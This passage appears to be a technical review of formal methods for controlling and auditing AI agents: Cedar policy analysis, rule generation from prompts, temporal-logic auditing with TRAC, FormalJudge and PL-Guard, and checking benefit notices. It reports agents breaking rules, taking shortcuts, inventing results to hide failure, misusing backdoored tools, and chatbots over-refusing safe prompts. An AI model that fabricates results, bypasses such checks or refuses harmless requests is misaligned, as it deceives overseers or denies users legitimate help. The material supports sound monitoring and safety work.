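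Cedar evaluates one request at a time. Dogwood, a compatible language that AWS released in mid-2026, lets rules refer to an agent's earlier actions. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis is not available for such rules.

### What analysis can prove about the rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests. This makes it less expressive than a language such as Python, but it lets a program turn Cedar rules into a formula that a solver can check for every possible request at once. To prove that John's rule never allows a refund of $500 or more, the solver looks for a request of at least that amount that the rule allows. No such request exists, so the property holds for all requests, including those that no one tested.

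AWS gives four examples of faults that this analysis finds:

| Question for the solver | Rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule ever allow anything? | The customer's tier must be Gold and also Platinum | No, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or" |
| Does the rule allow everything? | The order must be for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100 | Yes |
| Do two rules cancel out? | Permit refunds under $100 to Gold customers, and forbid refunds under $500 to Gold and Platinum customers | Yes, Gold customers get no refunds |
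| Does an edit widen access? | The ban on discounts for limited editions now applies only to orders over 200 items | Yes, an order for 73 now gets the discount |

The last of these is easy to misjudge by eye because the added condition makes the edit look stricter. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that when someone adds or changes a rule directly, AgentCore analyses it together with all the rules already in the engine.

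The solver can't determine whether these are the rules people wanted. On AWS's page, the requirement for John's rule is that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule has `< 500`, so John can't refund exactly $500. A search for general faults finds nothing wrong with the rule, because it allows some requests, denies others and has no conflicts. Comparing it with a second rule that used `<= 500` would reveal the difference, but somebody would have to write that second rule.

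The solver also can't check whether the context is true. In another AWS example, Platinum customers get a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, while the model fills in the quantity and product types. AWS notes that Cedar restricts these inputs to allowed values, but the model can still supply an allowed value that is false.

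Cedar rules check the values in the tool call. This hardly matters for the amount of a refund, provided the tool pays out that amount, but the order date in the call can be wrong. AWS shows a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and concludes that the gateway will deny any such refund. However, if the model enters a date within the 90-day limit for an older order, by mistake or because a customer misled it, Cedar will let the refund through. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, Cedar rules can access the caller's identity and the tool's inputs, but not a retailer's order records, so the refund tool would have to look up the date itself.

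### Generating rules from prompts and policy documents

AgentCore also accepts rules in English. A language model translates them into Cedar, and a validator checks the result against a schema, which AgentCore generates automatically to list the available tools and their inputs. The solver then looks for rules that allow everything or nothing, or that contain impossible conditions, and any errors are used to correct the rules. AWS writes that this loop "significantly improves the accuracy" of the rules but gives no figures. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns customers against phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against "A or B and C", which can be read two ways.

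In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate Cedar rules from the agent's system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the relevant policy documents, all of which a company already has. Two critics then examine the rules. The first is an ordinary program that uses Cedar's own software to find syntax errors, references to tools that don't exist, rules without effect and conflicts. The second is an LLM judge that compares the rules with the original text. It is the only critic that checks whether the rules mean the right thing. The language model revises the rules in response to both critics.

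The three researchers, who work at the company Sondera, tested the rules on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so another team, Hong and colleagues, had written one with 88 rules, using GPT-5.2 for the first draft. They enforced 23 of these rules with hand-written code. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agents through their Cedar rules and counted how many runs Cedar would have blocked:

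| Tasks | The agent's tools | Runs that broke the 23 rules | Runs that Cedar blocked | Runs that tried to change a record | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39% | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Purpose-built tools | 23% | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | The same, with the hand-written code | 0% | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 78% | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
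| Adversarial | Purpose-built tools | 62% | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | The same, with the hand-written code | 0% | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written code does. They cite the block rate, which they describe as consistently higher than the share of runs that broke the 23 rules, but it is lower in the runs with raw web requests. They also don't count how many of the 88 rules their Cedar rules cover. Their appendix has Cedar rules for 17 numbered provisions of the policy, some of which may contain several of the 88. Of the 29 prohibitions that fired at least once, 14 came from Hong's code, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fair. Four sections of the policy have no Cedar rules, because they concern what the agent says and Cedar controls only its actions.

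A high block rate is also a poor measure of quality. Cedar stopped 352 of the 358 runs in which an agent tried to change a record, including 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks. A single rule against all changes would have stopped all 358. The two prohibitions that fired most often, 416 times each, forbid any change until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. This is sensible for a hospital, and an agent that was refused might have asked for the confirmation and finished the task, but a replay of old runs can't show whether it would have. The researchers did not measure usefulness, and they warn that developers will switch off rules that are too strict.

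The published rules also rely on programs outside Cedar. For example, before an agent orders medication, the user must have confirmed that the patient's allergies were reviewed. Cedar only reads a true-or-false flag. Another program sets the flag when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none", so a remark about something else might set it. Cedar's decision follows exactly from the flag, but nobody has proved anything about the program that sets it.

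The rule set also permits everything it doesn't explicitly prohibit, whereas AgentCore denies by default. If the generator misses a prohibition in the policy document, the agent can do what the document forbids. If the rule set denied by default, a missed permission would only block something harmless, and someone would probably complain.

### Agreeing on a target before writing the policy

AWS and Mondl's team use solvers to look for general faults, and have a language model or a person judge whether a policy means what was intended. In *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer first approves the intended meaning in small pieces, and a solver then compares the finished policy with what the reviewer approved.

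Their example is a musician who shares a new album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is out, and the app should refuse everything else. AutoCedar works in three stages:

1. A language model proposes the vocabulary, such as tracks, albums and bands with their members. If it gave each user a role called "band member" instead, members of any band could download the album, and no later check would notice. The reviewer therefore has to catch such errors at this stage.
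2. The model works out which requests each sentence affects and turns each requirement into a short Cedar condition. The reviewer sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence. A program then combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.
3. The model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually gets a counterexample.

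To demonstrate the last stage, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver found a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and AutoCedar sent the model a message to tighten its conditions.

The reviewer can be a person or another language model. The final policy is provably correct relative to the floors and ceilings, but these cover only the actions that the document mentions. If the model added a rule permitting another action, the floors and ceilings would not exclude it.

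AutoCedar's third stage met every target on CedarBench, the team's set of 221 tasks with ready-made targets. It did so with each of two models, for less than five cents per task on average. On 100 of these tasks, GPT-5.5 met 85 targets in a single attempt without seeing them, 94 when it could retry with the solver's ordinary error messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's more specific messages.

But targets can be wrong. In a harder test, the researchers prepared 200 cases, each with a hidden reference policy and a description of it in English. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases. GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used, did so in 132 when it wrote the policy directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish, and the other 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because their targets were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required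 the policy to allow something that the reference denies. So about one in twelve of the policies that passed verification granted access they should have refused.

Real documents may be harder, since a language model wrote these descriptions from structured specifications and they are unusually explicit. Vatsa and colleagues also took 316 access requests from existing requirements for course registration, conference management and healthcare software. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Direct generation produced vocabularies that could express 253 and policies that decided 109 correctly. Most of the gap came from the healthcare software, where direct generation used such broad categories that it correctly decided 51 of the 189 requests it could express. For the other two systems, it correctly decided 58 of 64.

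The team has not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. People might catch errors in the target that a model misses, or they might approve dozens of small conditions without reading them closely.

### A solver, a script and a language model on the same decisions

An ordinary script, or a language model with a written policy, could also decide what an agent may do. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compared both with answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The programmer states facts and rules, such as:

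`deny(T) :- capability(T, shell_exec), network_access(T).`

This means "deny tool T if it can run system commands and use the network". A solver then computes an answer set, a consistent set of conclusions that each follow from the facts and rules. Rules can have exceptions, so a programmer can write that a tool is forbidden unless the current task requires it.

ToolGuardian decides whether to admit a tool at all and whether to allow a particular use of it during a task. The researchers collected facts about 16 tools from their descriptions, records of system activity, test runs and source code. Half of the tools had been altered to misbehave while keeping their harmless descriptions. All three deciders received the same facts. One was a script that added up risk scores and applied fixed checks, and another was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI.

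| | Answer set program | Script | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tools rejected (of 8) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Uses of tools decided correctly (of 20) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tokens per decision about a use | 0 | 0 | about 3,300 |

The answer set program was no more accurate than the language model. Without the facts from source code, all three deciders were right about 14 of the 16 tools. The source code revealed more harmful behaviour but also showed that some harmless tools had powerful abilities. When the deciders had these facts, none of them admitted any harmless tool without restrictions. The perfect scores in the third row are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the 20 scenarios along with the rules.

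Explicit rules mattered more than the type of decider. The language model got 15 of the 20 uses right when the researchers removed the detailed rules from its prompt but left the facts. The reported scores imply that 14 of the 20 should have been refused, so a system that refused everything would have done almost as well. The script fell to 16 when it lost its rules about combinations of tools, such as reading a database and then updating an outside service. The researchers didn't test a weakened version of the answer set program, so the study can't show whether it would have done better. PolicyGuard's results on contracts also suggested that explicit rules mattered more.

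The two methods differ more in the resources they need than in their accuracy. The language model would process about 3.3 million tokens to authorise a thousand tool calls by an agent. The solver's running time was negligible, but people had to design the vocabulary, write the rules and their exceptions, and test the results. The answer set program gives the same decision every time for the same request and shows which rules produced it.

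Ravindran and Deochake warn that executable rules do not prove that a policy is complete. If a rule lacks a needed exception, or nobody recorded a relevant fact about a tool, the solver will make the same wrong decision every time. They recommend scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately introduces an error into a rule to see whether any existing test fails.

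## Auditing agents against rules about the order of events

Cedar decides on each tool call separately, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on earlier events, such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed", unless another program keeps track of those events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms for checking such rules. At each step of the agent's log, a labelling function, usually a language model, decides which basic facts hold, such as "payment confirmed". An ordinary program then checks whether the sequence of facts breaks a rule. TRAC needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so outside auditors can use it, either on a finished log or while the agent works.

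### Rules about time

TRAC's rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. A formula joins basic facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and with four operators about time:

| Operator | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `always P` | P holds now and at every later step | `always (if red_light then stop)` |
| `eventually P` | P holds now or at some later step | `eventually paid` |
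| `next P` | P holds at the following step | `always (if open_door then next walk_through)` |
| `P until Q` | Q holds now or later, and P holds at every step before that | `(not ship) until paid` |

The last example is the shop's rule. Another rule requires an agent to eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. This becomes `always (if invoiced then eventually paid)`, and the agent complies whether it pays at the next step or months later.

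These formulas describe sequences that never end, but a log does end, so TRAC has three verdicts. A rule is Violated if no continuation of the log could satisfy it, and Satisfied if no continuation could break it. Otherwise the verdict is "Not violated or satisfied yet", or open for short. The shop's rule stays open while nothing happens. It becomes Violated if the agent ships before the payment arrives, and Satisfied if the payment arrives first.

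While the agent is still running, an auditor can never conclude that it has kept or broken the invoice rule, because it could still pay an overdue invoice or ignore the next one. Alamdari and colleagues use this rule as a leading example, but under their definitions TRAC could never report a breach of it. An auditor needs either a deadline or a convention that invoices still unpaid when the log ends count as breaches. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adopts such a convention in a similar system, which postpones judging "eventually" rules until the agent's run is over.

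Deadlines counted in steps are easy to write. For example, one rule in TRAC's tests requires an agent to use a knife within four steps of picking it up. A deadline in days requires timestamps and a logic that can refer to them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that a limit on a rate, such as the share of false alarms over a rolling period, requires a language that can also do arithmetic.

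The shop's formula also slightly mistranslates the English sentence. `(not ship) until paid` requires the customer to pay eventually, which the English doesn't. If a customer abandons an order, the rule is neither satisfied nor violated when the log ends, and an auditor who assumes that nothing happens afterward will flag a shop that did nothing wrong. Adding `or always (not ship)` fixes this, because the same auditor would then count the rule as satisfied if the shop never shipped.

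### Rewriting a rule step by step

TRAC checks formulas by progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the log must still satisfy:

- A basic fact becomes True if the labels for this step include it, and False if they don't.
- `next P` becomes `P`.
- `always P` becomes P rewritten, and `always P`.
- `eventually P` becomes P rewritten, or `eventually P`.
- `P until Q` becomes Q rewritten, or else P rewritten together with `P until Q`.

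Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that something must be picked up and later put down:

`eventually (pickup and next eventually putdown)`

Suppose a robot picks up a cup. The rewriting then goes as follows:

1. The rule for "eventually" gives the part in brackets, rewritten, or the original formula.
2. In the brackets, `pickup` becomes True, and `next eventually putdown` becomes `eventually putdown`.
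3. The result is `(True and eventually putdown)` or the original formula.
4. "True and" makes no difference, so the program drops it. The original formula can go too, because it also requires a later putdown. What remains is `eventually putdown`.

Over a short log, the formula changes twice:

| Step | What the robot does | What the rest of the log must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks around | `eventually (pickup and next eventually putdown)` | Open |
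| 2 | Picks up the cup | `eventually putdown` | Open |
| 3 | Crosses the room | `eventually putdown` | Open |
| 4 | Puts down the cup | True | Satisfied |

Whenever a formula changes, TRAC adds the step number, the agent's input and output, the labels and the remaining formula to an audit trail. In this example, the trail would contain entries for steps 2 and 4. When an agent breaks a rule, that rule's formula becomes False, and the trail shows which step caused it. TRAC keeps each rule as a separate formula, while many monitoring programs compile their rules into a single state machine. TRAC can therefore also identify the broken rule, and users can add or remove rules without rebuilding anything.

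The trail is less helpful when the labels are wrong. Suppose a customer pays at step 2, the language model fails to label the payment, and the agent ships at step 3. TRAC reports a violation with a trail that lists only step 3, because the missed payment left the formula unchanged at step 2. An auditor could find the mistake only by searching the original log for a payment.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that its Violated and Satisfied verdicts are always correct if the labelling function never reports a false fact or misses a relevant one. The theorem doesn't cover open verdicts, and TRAC may leave a rule open after its outcome is settled. For example, no log can satisfy `(eventually ship) and always (not ship)`, but TRAC would leave this rule open until the agent shipped something. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases rarely occur in real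 specifications.

### One payment for many orders

The basic version of TRAC stops checking a rule after the first definite verdict. The version used in the experiments restarts the rule after each verdict to count repeated violations, so its results depend on exactly what each fact means. If `paid` is true only at the step when the payment arrives, the shop's rule is satisfied at that step and restarts, and the proper shipment at the next step counts as a violation. If `paid` stays true from then on, that shipment passes, but so does every later one, including shipments for unpaid orders.

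The formula does not connect a payment to a particular order. An auditor can get around this by writing a separate rule for each order, with its own facts, as the researchers' delivery rules do for packages. Elkoussy and Perez instead use a richer logic with variables, so one rule can cover every file or every order.

### The audit experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with LLM judges on logs from three simulated environments. The logs came from language model agents that had been told the rules but didn't always follow them.

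| Environment | Task | Number of rules | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Prepare a meal | 4 | After taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| ScienceWorld | Take a measurement with a thermometer | 5 | Measure substance B's temperature before putting it in a box |

The simplest judge received the log and the rules in English, and had to list the violations for every action. A second judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule. A third received the examples and a correct list of the facts that held at each step. With TRAC, the language model only labelled the facts, and progression used those labels to find violations. The team tried six models in these roles, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and computed F1 scores over 40 runs.

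TRAC scored highest in all three environments, though the scores appear only in a chart. With a small model as the labeller, it did better than the largest models did as judges. Giving a judge the correct facts didn't reliably help, and judges still made mistakes. This suggests that their main difficulty was combining facts over time, rather than identifying them.

The comparison favours TRAC in two ways. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels from code written for each environment, so if a formula differed from the English rule, a judge that applied the English correctly would lose points. The judges also had a bigger task, because they received a whole log and up to 27 rules at once, while the labeller only had to identify which facts held at a given step. A judge that checked one rule at a time might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one.

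### How wrong the labels were

The theorem's condition didn't hold in the experiment. In the trucks environment, between 77% and 79% of the models' labels were correct:

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In the trucks environment, more than one label in five was wrong, so Alamdari and colleagues' description of the models as "highly effective" at labelling fits only the other two environments. Larger models did no better with trucks than small ones, so the cause probably lies in the task. The models were prompted to judge whether an action makes a fact true, but some of the rules concern the state of the truck, such as whether a storage area is free, which depends on what the agent loaded and unloaded earlier.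 If this is the cause, a program that tracked the truck's contents would help more than a better language model.

An average also doesn't show which errors matter. If a rule requires package 2 to arrive before package 1, wrongly labelling package 1 as delivered can produce a false alarm, while the same error about package 2 can hide a real violation. Errors about other packages don't affect the verdict. TRAC's high scores show that many of the errors didn't make its verdicts wrong, but an auditor can't rely on the theorem for any particular verdict.

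Other facts, such as whether a greeting was warm, have no exact test. One of the paper's example rules for a customer service agent begins "Always warmly greet the customer". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the "formalism trap", in which a formal version of a social concept leaves out part of that concept.

### Testing judges on made-up sequences

To study the judges' weakness separately, the researchers generated random sequences with steps such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". These sequences are trivial to label. A model had to say whether a sequence satisfied a rule. Half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

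The simple rule required one event and, at some later step, another. The complex rule allowed 16 different routes to the same final event. For instance, a toucan had to appear first, then a crane or a pelican, then further choices, and finally a deer. The team varied three things:

- **The gap between events**, from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, the smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell to nearly chance level. The largest models coped with the simple rule but declined in a similar way on the complex one.
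- **The number of rules**, from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as rules were added, again for smaller models on simple rules and for all models on complex ones.
- **The number of things described at each step.** The pattern was the same.

The researchers also reworded the rules, first in more precise English and then with the formula included. Neither reliably helped.

In the first test, the sequences grew longer as the gap grew, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of length. More importantly, the models date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools. Current models are much stronger, and one with the ability to run code could write a short script to check the order of two events. Alamdari and colleagues suggest having language models write monitoring programs. The stronger argument for a separate checker is still that its results are repeatable.

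TRAC was not tested on these sequences, because with correct labels it makes no mistakes on them.

### Stepping in before a violation

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It samples what the agent might do over the next three steps, checks each possibility against the rules, and intervenes if the estimated risk is too high. One intervention samples five actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations. Another adds the remaining formula, in English, to the agent's prompt. A third takes the action from a copy of the model that has been told only to obey the rules.

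For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations, and the agents completed about as much of their tasks as before. No method worked best in every case. The researchers chose models that were capable but still broke rules fairly often, so the benefit would probably be smaller for agents that rarely break them.

### Taking the facts from recorded tool calls

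Elkoussy and Perez avoid most labelling by writing rules about the tool calls themselves. A log already contains each tool's name, inputs and result, so a program can check whether an agent called `search` before `cite` without interpreting any text.

They tested seven newer models on procedures that required between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Every model was worst at following the overall order of calls. Models passed 11% to 69% of the checks on overall order, compared with 65% to 100% of the checks on choosing the right branch of a procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Many of these failures seem to have come from shortcuts, such as making calls in one batch when the procedure required them one after another. These shortcuts are harmless with arithmetic, but not when an agent ships goods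 and requests payment in the same batch. A check on the final result might not reveal that error.

Blocking had mixed effects. When the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it, five of the seven models complied better. When it ended the run after repeated violations, three of the seven complied worse than with no blocking, partly because they lost the chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez note that stopping an agent halfway through a series of transactions can also do harm. Experts in the field still have to write the rules, and the method can't judge whether a greeting was warm.

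The log must also contain the events that the rules refer to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed existing logs against rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. Those logs contained no approvals, so every deletion or payment looked unapproved, and the rules in effect banned those actions. None of the logs in the study had timestamps, so deadlines could not be checked either. A company that wants to audit its agents against such rules must therefore first record approvals and times.

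### FormalJudge lets a model write the rules

In TRAC, people write the formulas, or a program converts them from rules already in another formal language. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step too. For each task, the model breaks the user's request into small factual questions. A program answers the questions it can from structured data, such as prices, and the model answers the rest. The system then generates a specification in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and the Z3 solver checks whether the facts satisfy it.

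In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if flying, "hotel must start on arrival day". The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The specification has two conditions:

| Condition | With the agent's bookings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `total_cost <= budget` | 750 ≤ 800 | Pass |
| `if has_flight then checkin >= arrival` | 15 March ≥ 16 March | Fail |

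The verdict is correct, but the second condition isn't what the user asked for. That condition would also accept a hotel stay that starts on 17 March and leaves the traveller without a room for the first night. The solver can't detect this because the request is not part of its input.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on logs from seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judging model. One benchmark covers unsafe behaviour, another covers errands such as travel bookings, and the third covers agents that invent results to hide a failure. Averaged over the seven agents, the accuracies were:

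| Method | Unsafe behaviour | Errands | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| LLM judge with the log in a structured format | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| LLM judge that can write and run Python | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

The FormalJudge paper reports an average gain of 16.6% over a plain LLM judge, though the accuracies it lists imply nearly 18 percentage points. With FormalJudge, a 7-billion-parameter model was over 90% accurate at detecting results invented by a 72-billion-parameter agent.

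Accuracy here means agreement with a majority vote of three frontier models, each of which judged every log three times. Zhou and colleagues argue that LLM judges are unreliable, yet they took their reference answers from LLM judges, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, they also used inside FormalJudge. No humans labelled the logs, so the results show that FormalJudge comes closer to the panel's verdicts than other methods do, but not how often those verdicts were right.

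The paper's explanation for the gain over Python is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues write that a Python script checks specific cases, while Dafny can prove a property for all possible inputs. But once the facts from a log are fixed values, there is only one case to check, and Python can also check that 750 is at most 800. The gain more likely comes from breaking the request into small questions, much as explicit rules helped in the tests of ToolGuardian and PolicyGuard.

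Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes breaks the request down wrongly or extracts a wrong fact. TRAC can also extract wrong facts, but it avoids many of the errors in breaking down requests because people can inspect its formulas before the audit begins. FormalJudge needs less preparation and can handle unanticipated requests, but nobody has approved the rules it applies.

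### PL-Guard carries doubt into the verdict

TRAC's labeller must output true or false even when it is uncertain. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same labelling problem but retains the uncertainty. Its system checks single chatbot answers against a safety policy and doesn't deal with the order of events.

For each fact, PL-Guard asks a language model whether it is true and reads off the scores that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. The score for "True", divided by the sum of the two, serves as the probability of the fact. ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, then applies the policy's rules. One rule reads roughly:

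`over_refusal :- benign_context, response_refuses`

This means the chatbot has been too cautious if it refused a harmless request. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to blow up a balloon. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 to the chatbot having refused and 0.621 to the context being harmless. ProbLog multiplies the two and gets about 0.54, which is just above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructed the chatbot to answer.

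True-or-false labels would have marked both facts as true and made the verdict look certain. Such labels can also change the verdict. If a rule needs three facts and each has a probability of 0.75, a true-or-false labeller accepts all three and reports a breach, whereas the product of the probabilities is 0.42, which is below the threshold. Multiplying assumes that the facts are independent, but one model judges all of them from the same text, so a single misreading could distort several probabilities at once.

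The team tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The chatbot was Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and a different language model graded the answers:

| Method | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 5 (2.0%) | 44 (22.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 83 (33.2%) | 0 (0.0%) |
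| LLM judge | 13 (5.2%) | 12 (6.0%) |
| PL-Guard | 36 (14.4%) | 1 (0.5%) |

Compared with the LLM judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but also refused 23 more harmless requests. This is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal, and most operators would probably say it is. The experiment doesn't show that the probabilities caused this difference, because the team didn't test the same rules with true-or-false labels. With 4 facts in the policy instead of 16, PL-Guard let through four harmful answers instead of one. Using 24 facts brought no further improvement.

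Probabilities don't help when the model is confidently wrong. One prompt, which XSTest classes as unsafe, asked how to get another person's official record. The model gave the request a 0.060 probability of being harmful, and ProbLog computed a 0.006 probability of a harmful answer, so PL-Guard let the answer through. The trace shows that the problem was in the labels, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about other people's records and the user's authorisation. They also point out that the answer, which directed the user to a government office, was arguably safe.

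The scores are not calibrated, so a fact with a score of 0.9 may be true much more or much less than 90% of the time. Calibration would matter even more if someone combined this approach with rules about order. If each step in a 100-step log has an independent 1% chance of being falsely labeled "shipped", the chance of at least one false label is 63%. A single false label before payment is enough to cause a false alarm.

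## Checking the reasons given for public benefit decisions

A solver can check the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. When a California county refuses or ends food assistance, it must send the household a Notice of Action, a letter that explains the legal basis. Software may have helped make the decision, and the household usually can't see how, so the notice is often all the household has to argue against. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that compares these notices with the rules of CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme SNAP.

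The system checks whether the explanation for a decision matches the law, not whether the decision itself was lawful. A county could rightly end somebody's benefits because their income is too high, but give the wrong reason by writing that they live in the wrong county. It could also miscalculate somebody's income and unlawfully end their benefits, while correctly writing that people above the income limit are ineligible. If the system finds a contradiction, the justification fails, but the person may still be ineligible.

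### From regulations and notices to logic

The system works in four steps:

1. A program extracts terms such as "gross income" and "exceeds" from the CalFresh regulations and arranges them in an ontology, under headings such as income, residency and student status. It merges terms with nearly the same meaning. Each term keeps a citation to the regulations.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision into a logical rule that uses only these terms. The program stores the rule with the provision's number.
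3. The same model translates the explanation in the notice into the same terms. The program adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. A solver decides whether the rules, the explanation, the facts and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a small set of statements that conflict, and the program looks up their citations.

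Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla illustrate this with a 2020 case from San Diego County. A man who lived alone earned $12 an hour for 14 hours a week at Target and received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks. The county converted these to monthly amounts of $728.11 and $1,950.30, and ended his food assistance because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The solver found no contradiction. The researchers then kept the explanation but changed the decision to "eligible":

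| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| If gross income exceeds the limit, the applicant is not eligible | Regulation §63-409.111 |
| Gross income is $2,678.41 | Case file |
| The limit is $2,082 | Case file |
| The applicant is eligible | The altered decision |

The first three statements imply that the man is not eligible, which contradicts the fourth. Any three of the four statements could be true together. Only the first comes from the regulations, so the system names §63-409.111 as the provision that the explanation and decision can't both satisfy.

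The real dispute was over whether the man's unemployment benefits counted as income. He testified that someone had told him they wouldn't. Without them, his income would have been $728.11, far below the limit. Another provision does count them, so the county was right. But the system takes the total income as a fact, so it would have accepted the same notice even if the county had been wrong to count them.

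### What the tests covered

The researchers took 50 cases from California's public database of appeal decisions, ten for each of five topics. They didn't have the original files, so they reconstructed the notices and facts from the decisions. They tested each case once as it stood and once with the outcome reversed:

| Topic | Original cases accepted | Reversed cases rejected | F1 score for naming the provision |
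|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Income | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that the system consistently included the expected provision. If it always did, the income score of 0.51 means only about one in three of the provisions it named was the expected one. Those provisions could still give an appeal lawyer a useful shortlist.

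The high accuracy of the verdicts shows little about how well the system would check real notices, because a reversed outcome is an easy contradiction to find. In the San Diego case, the notice itself states that an income above the limit makes the man ineligible. That statement and his income are enough to rule out an approval, even without the regulations. No notice in the test misstated the law, although the system is meant to find such notices.

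Some false statements in notices would probably pass the check. For example, students can get CalFresh if they meet one of several exemptions. Suppose a county refuses a student who meets one, and writes that students are ineligible. The rules printed in the paper give only grounds for refusal, so they can't prove that this student is eligible. The solver therefore finds no contradiction between the rules, the false claim, the facts and the refusal, and accepts the notice. Amazon's check of chatbot answers separates conclusions that must be true from those that only could be. A checker of notices needs to do the same, by testing whether the regulations and facts prove the outcome without relying on the notice's own claim.

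Two of the printed rules also contain translation errors. The regulation "Any student shall meet at least one allowable exemption to be eligible" became "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption". The new version leaves out eligibility, so a correct refusal of a student without an exemption would contradict it. The formal income rule leaves out an exception: according to the San Diego decision, the gross income limit doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. If a county correctly approved a 70-year-old with an income above the limit, the solver would report a breach of §63-409.111. Adding a separate rule for older people wouldn't fix this, because in standard logic a new rule can't cancel an old one.

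### How Catala handles exceptions

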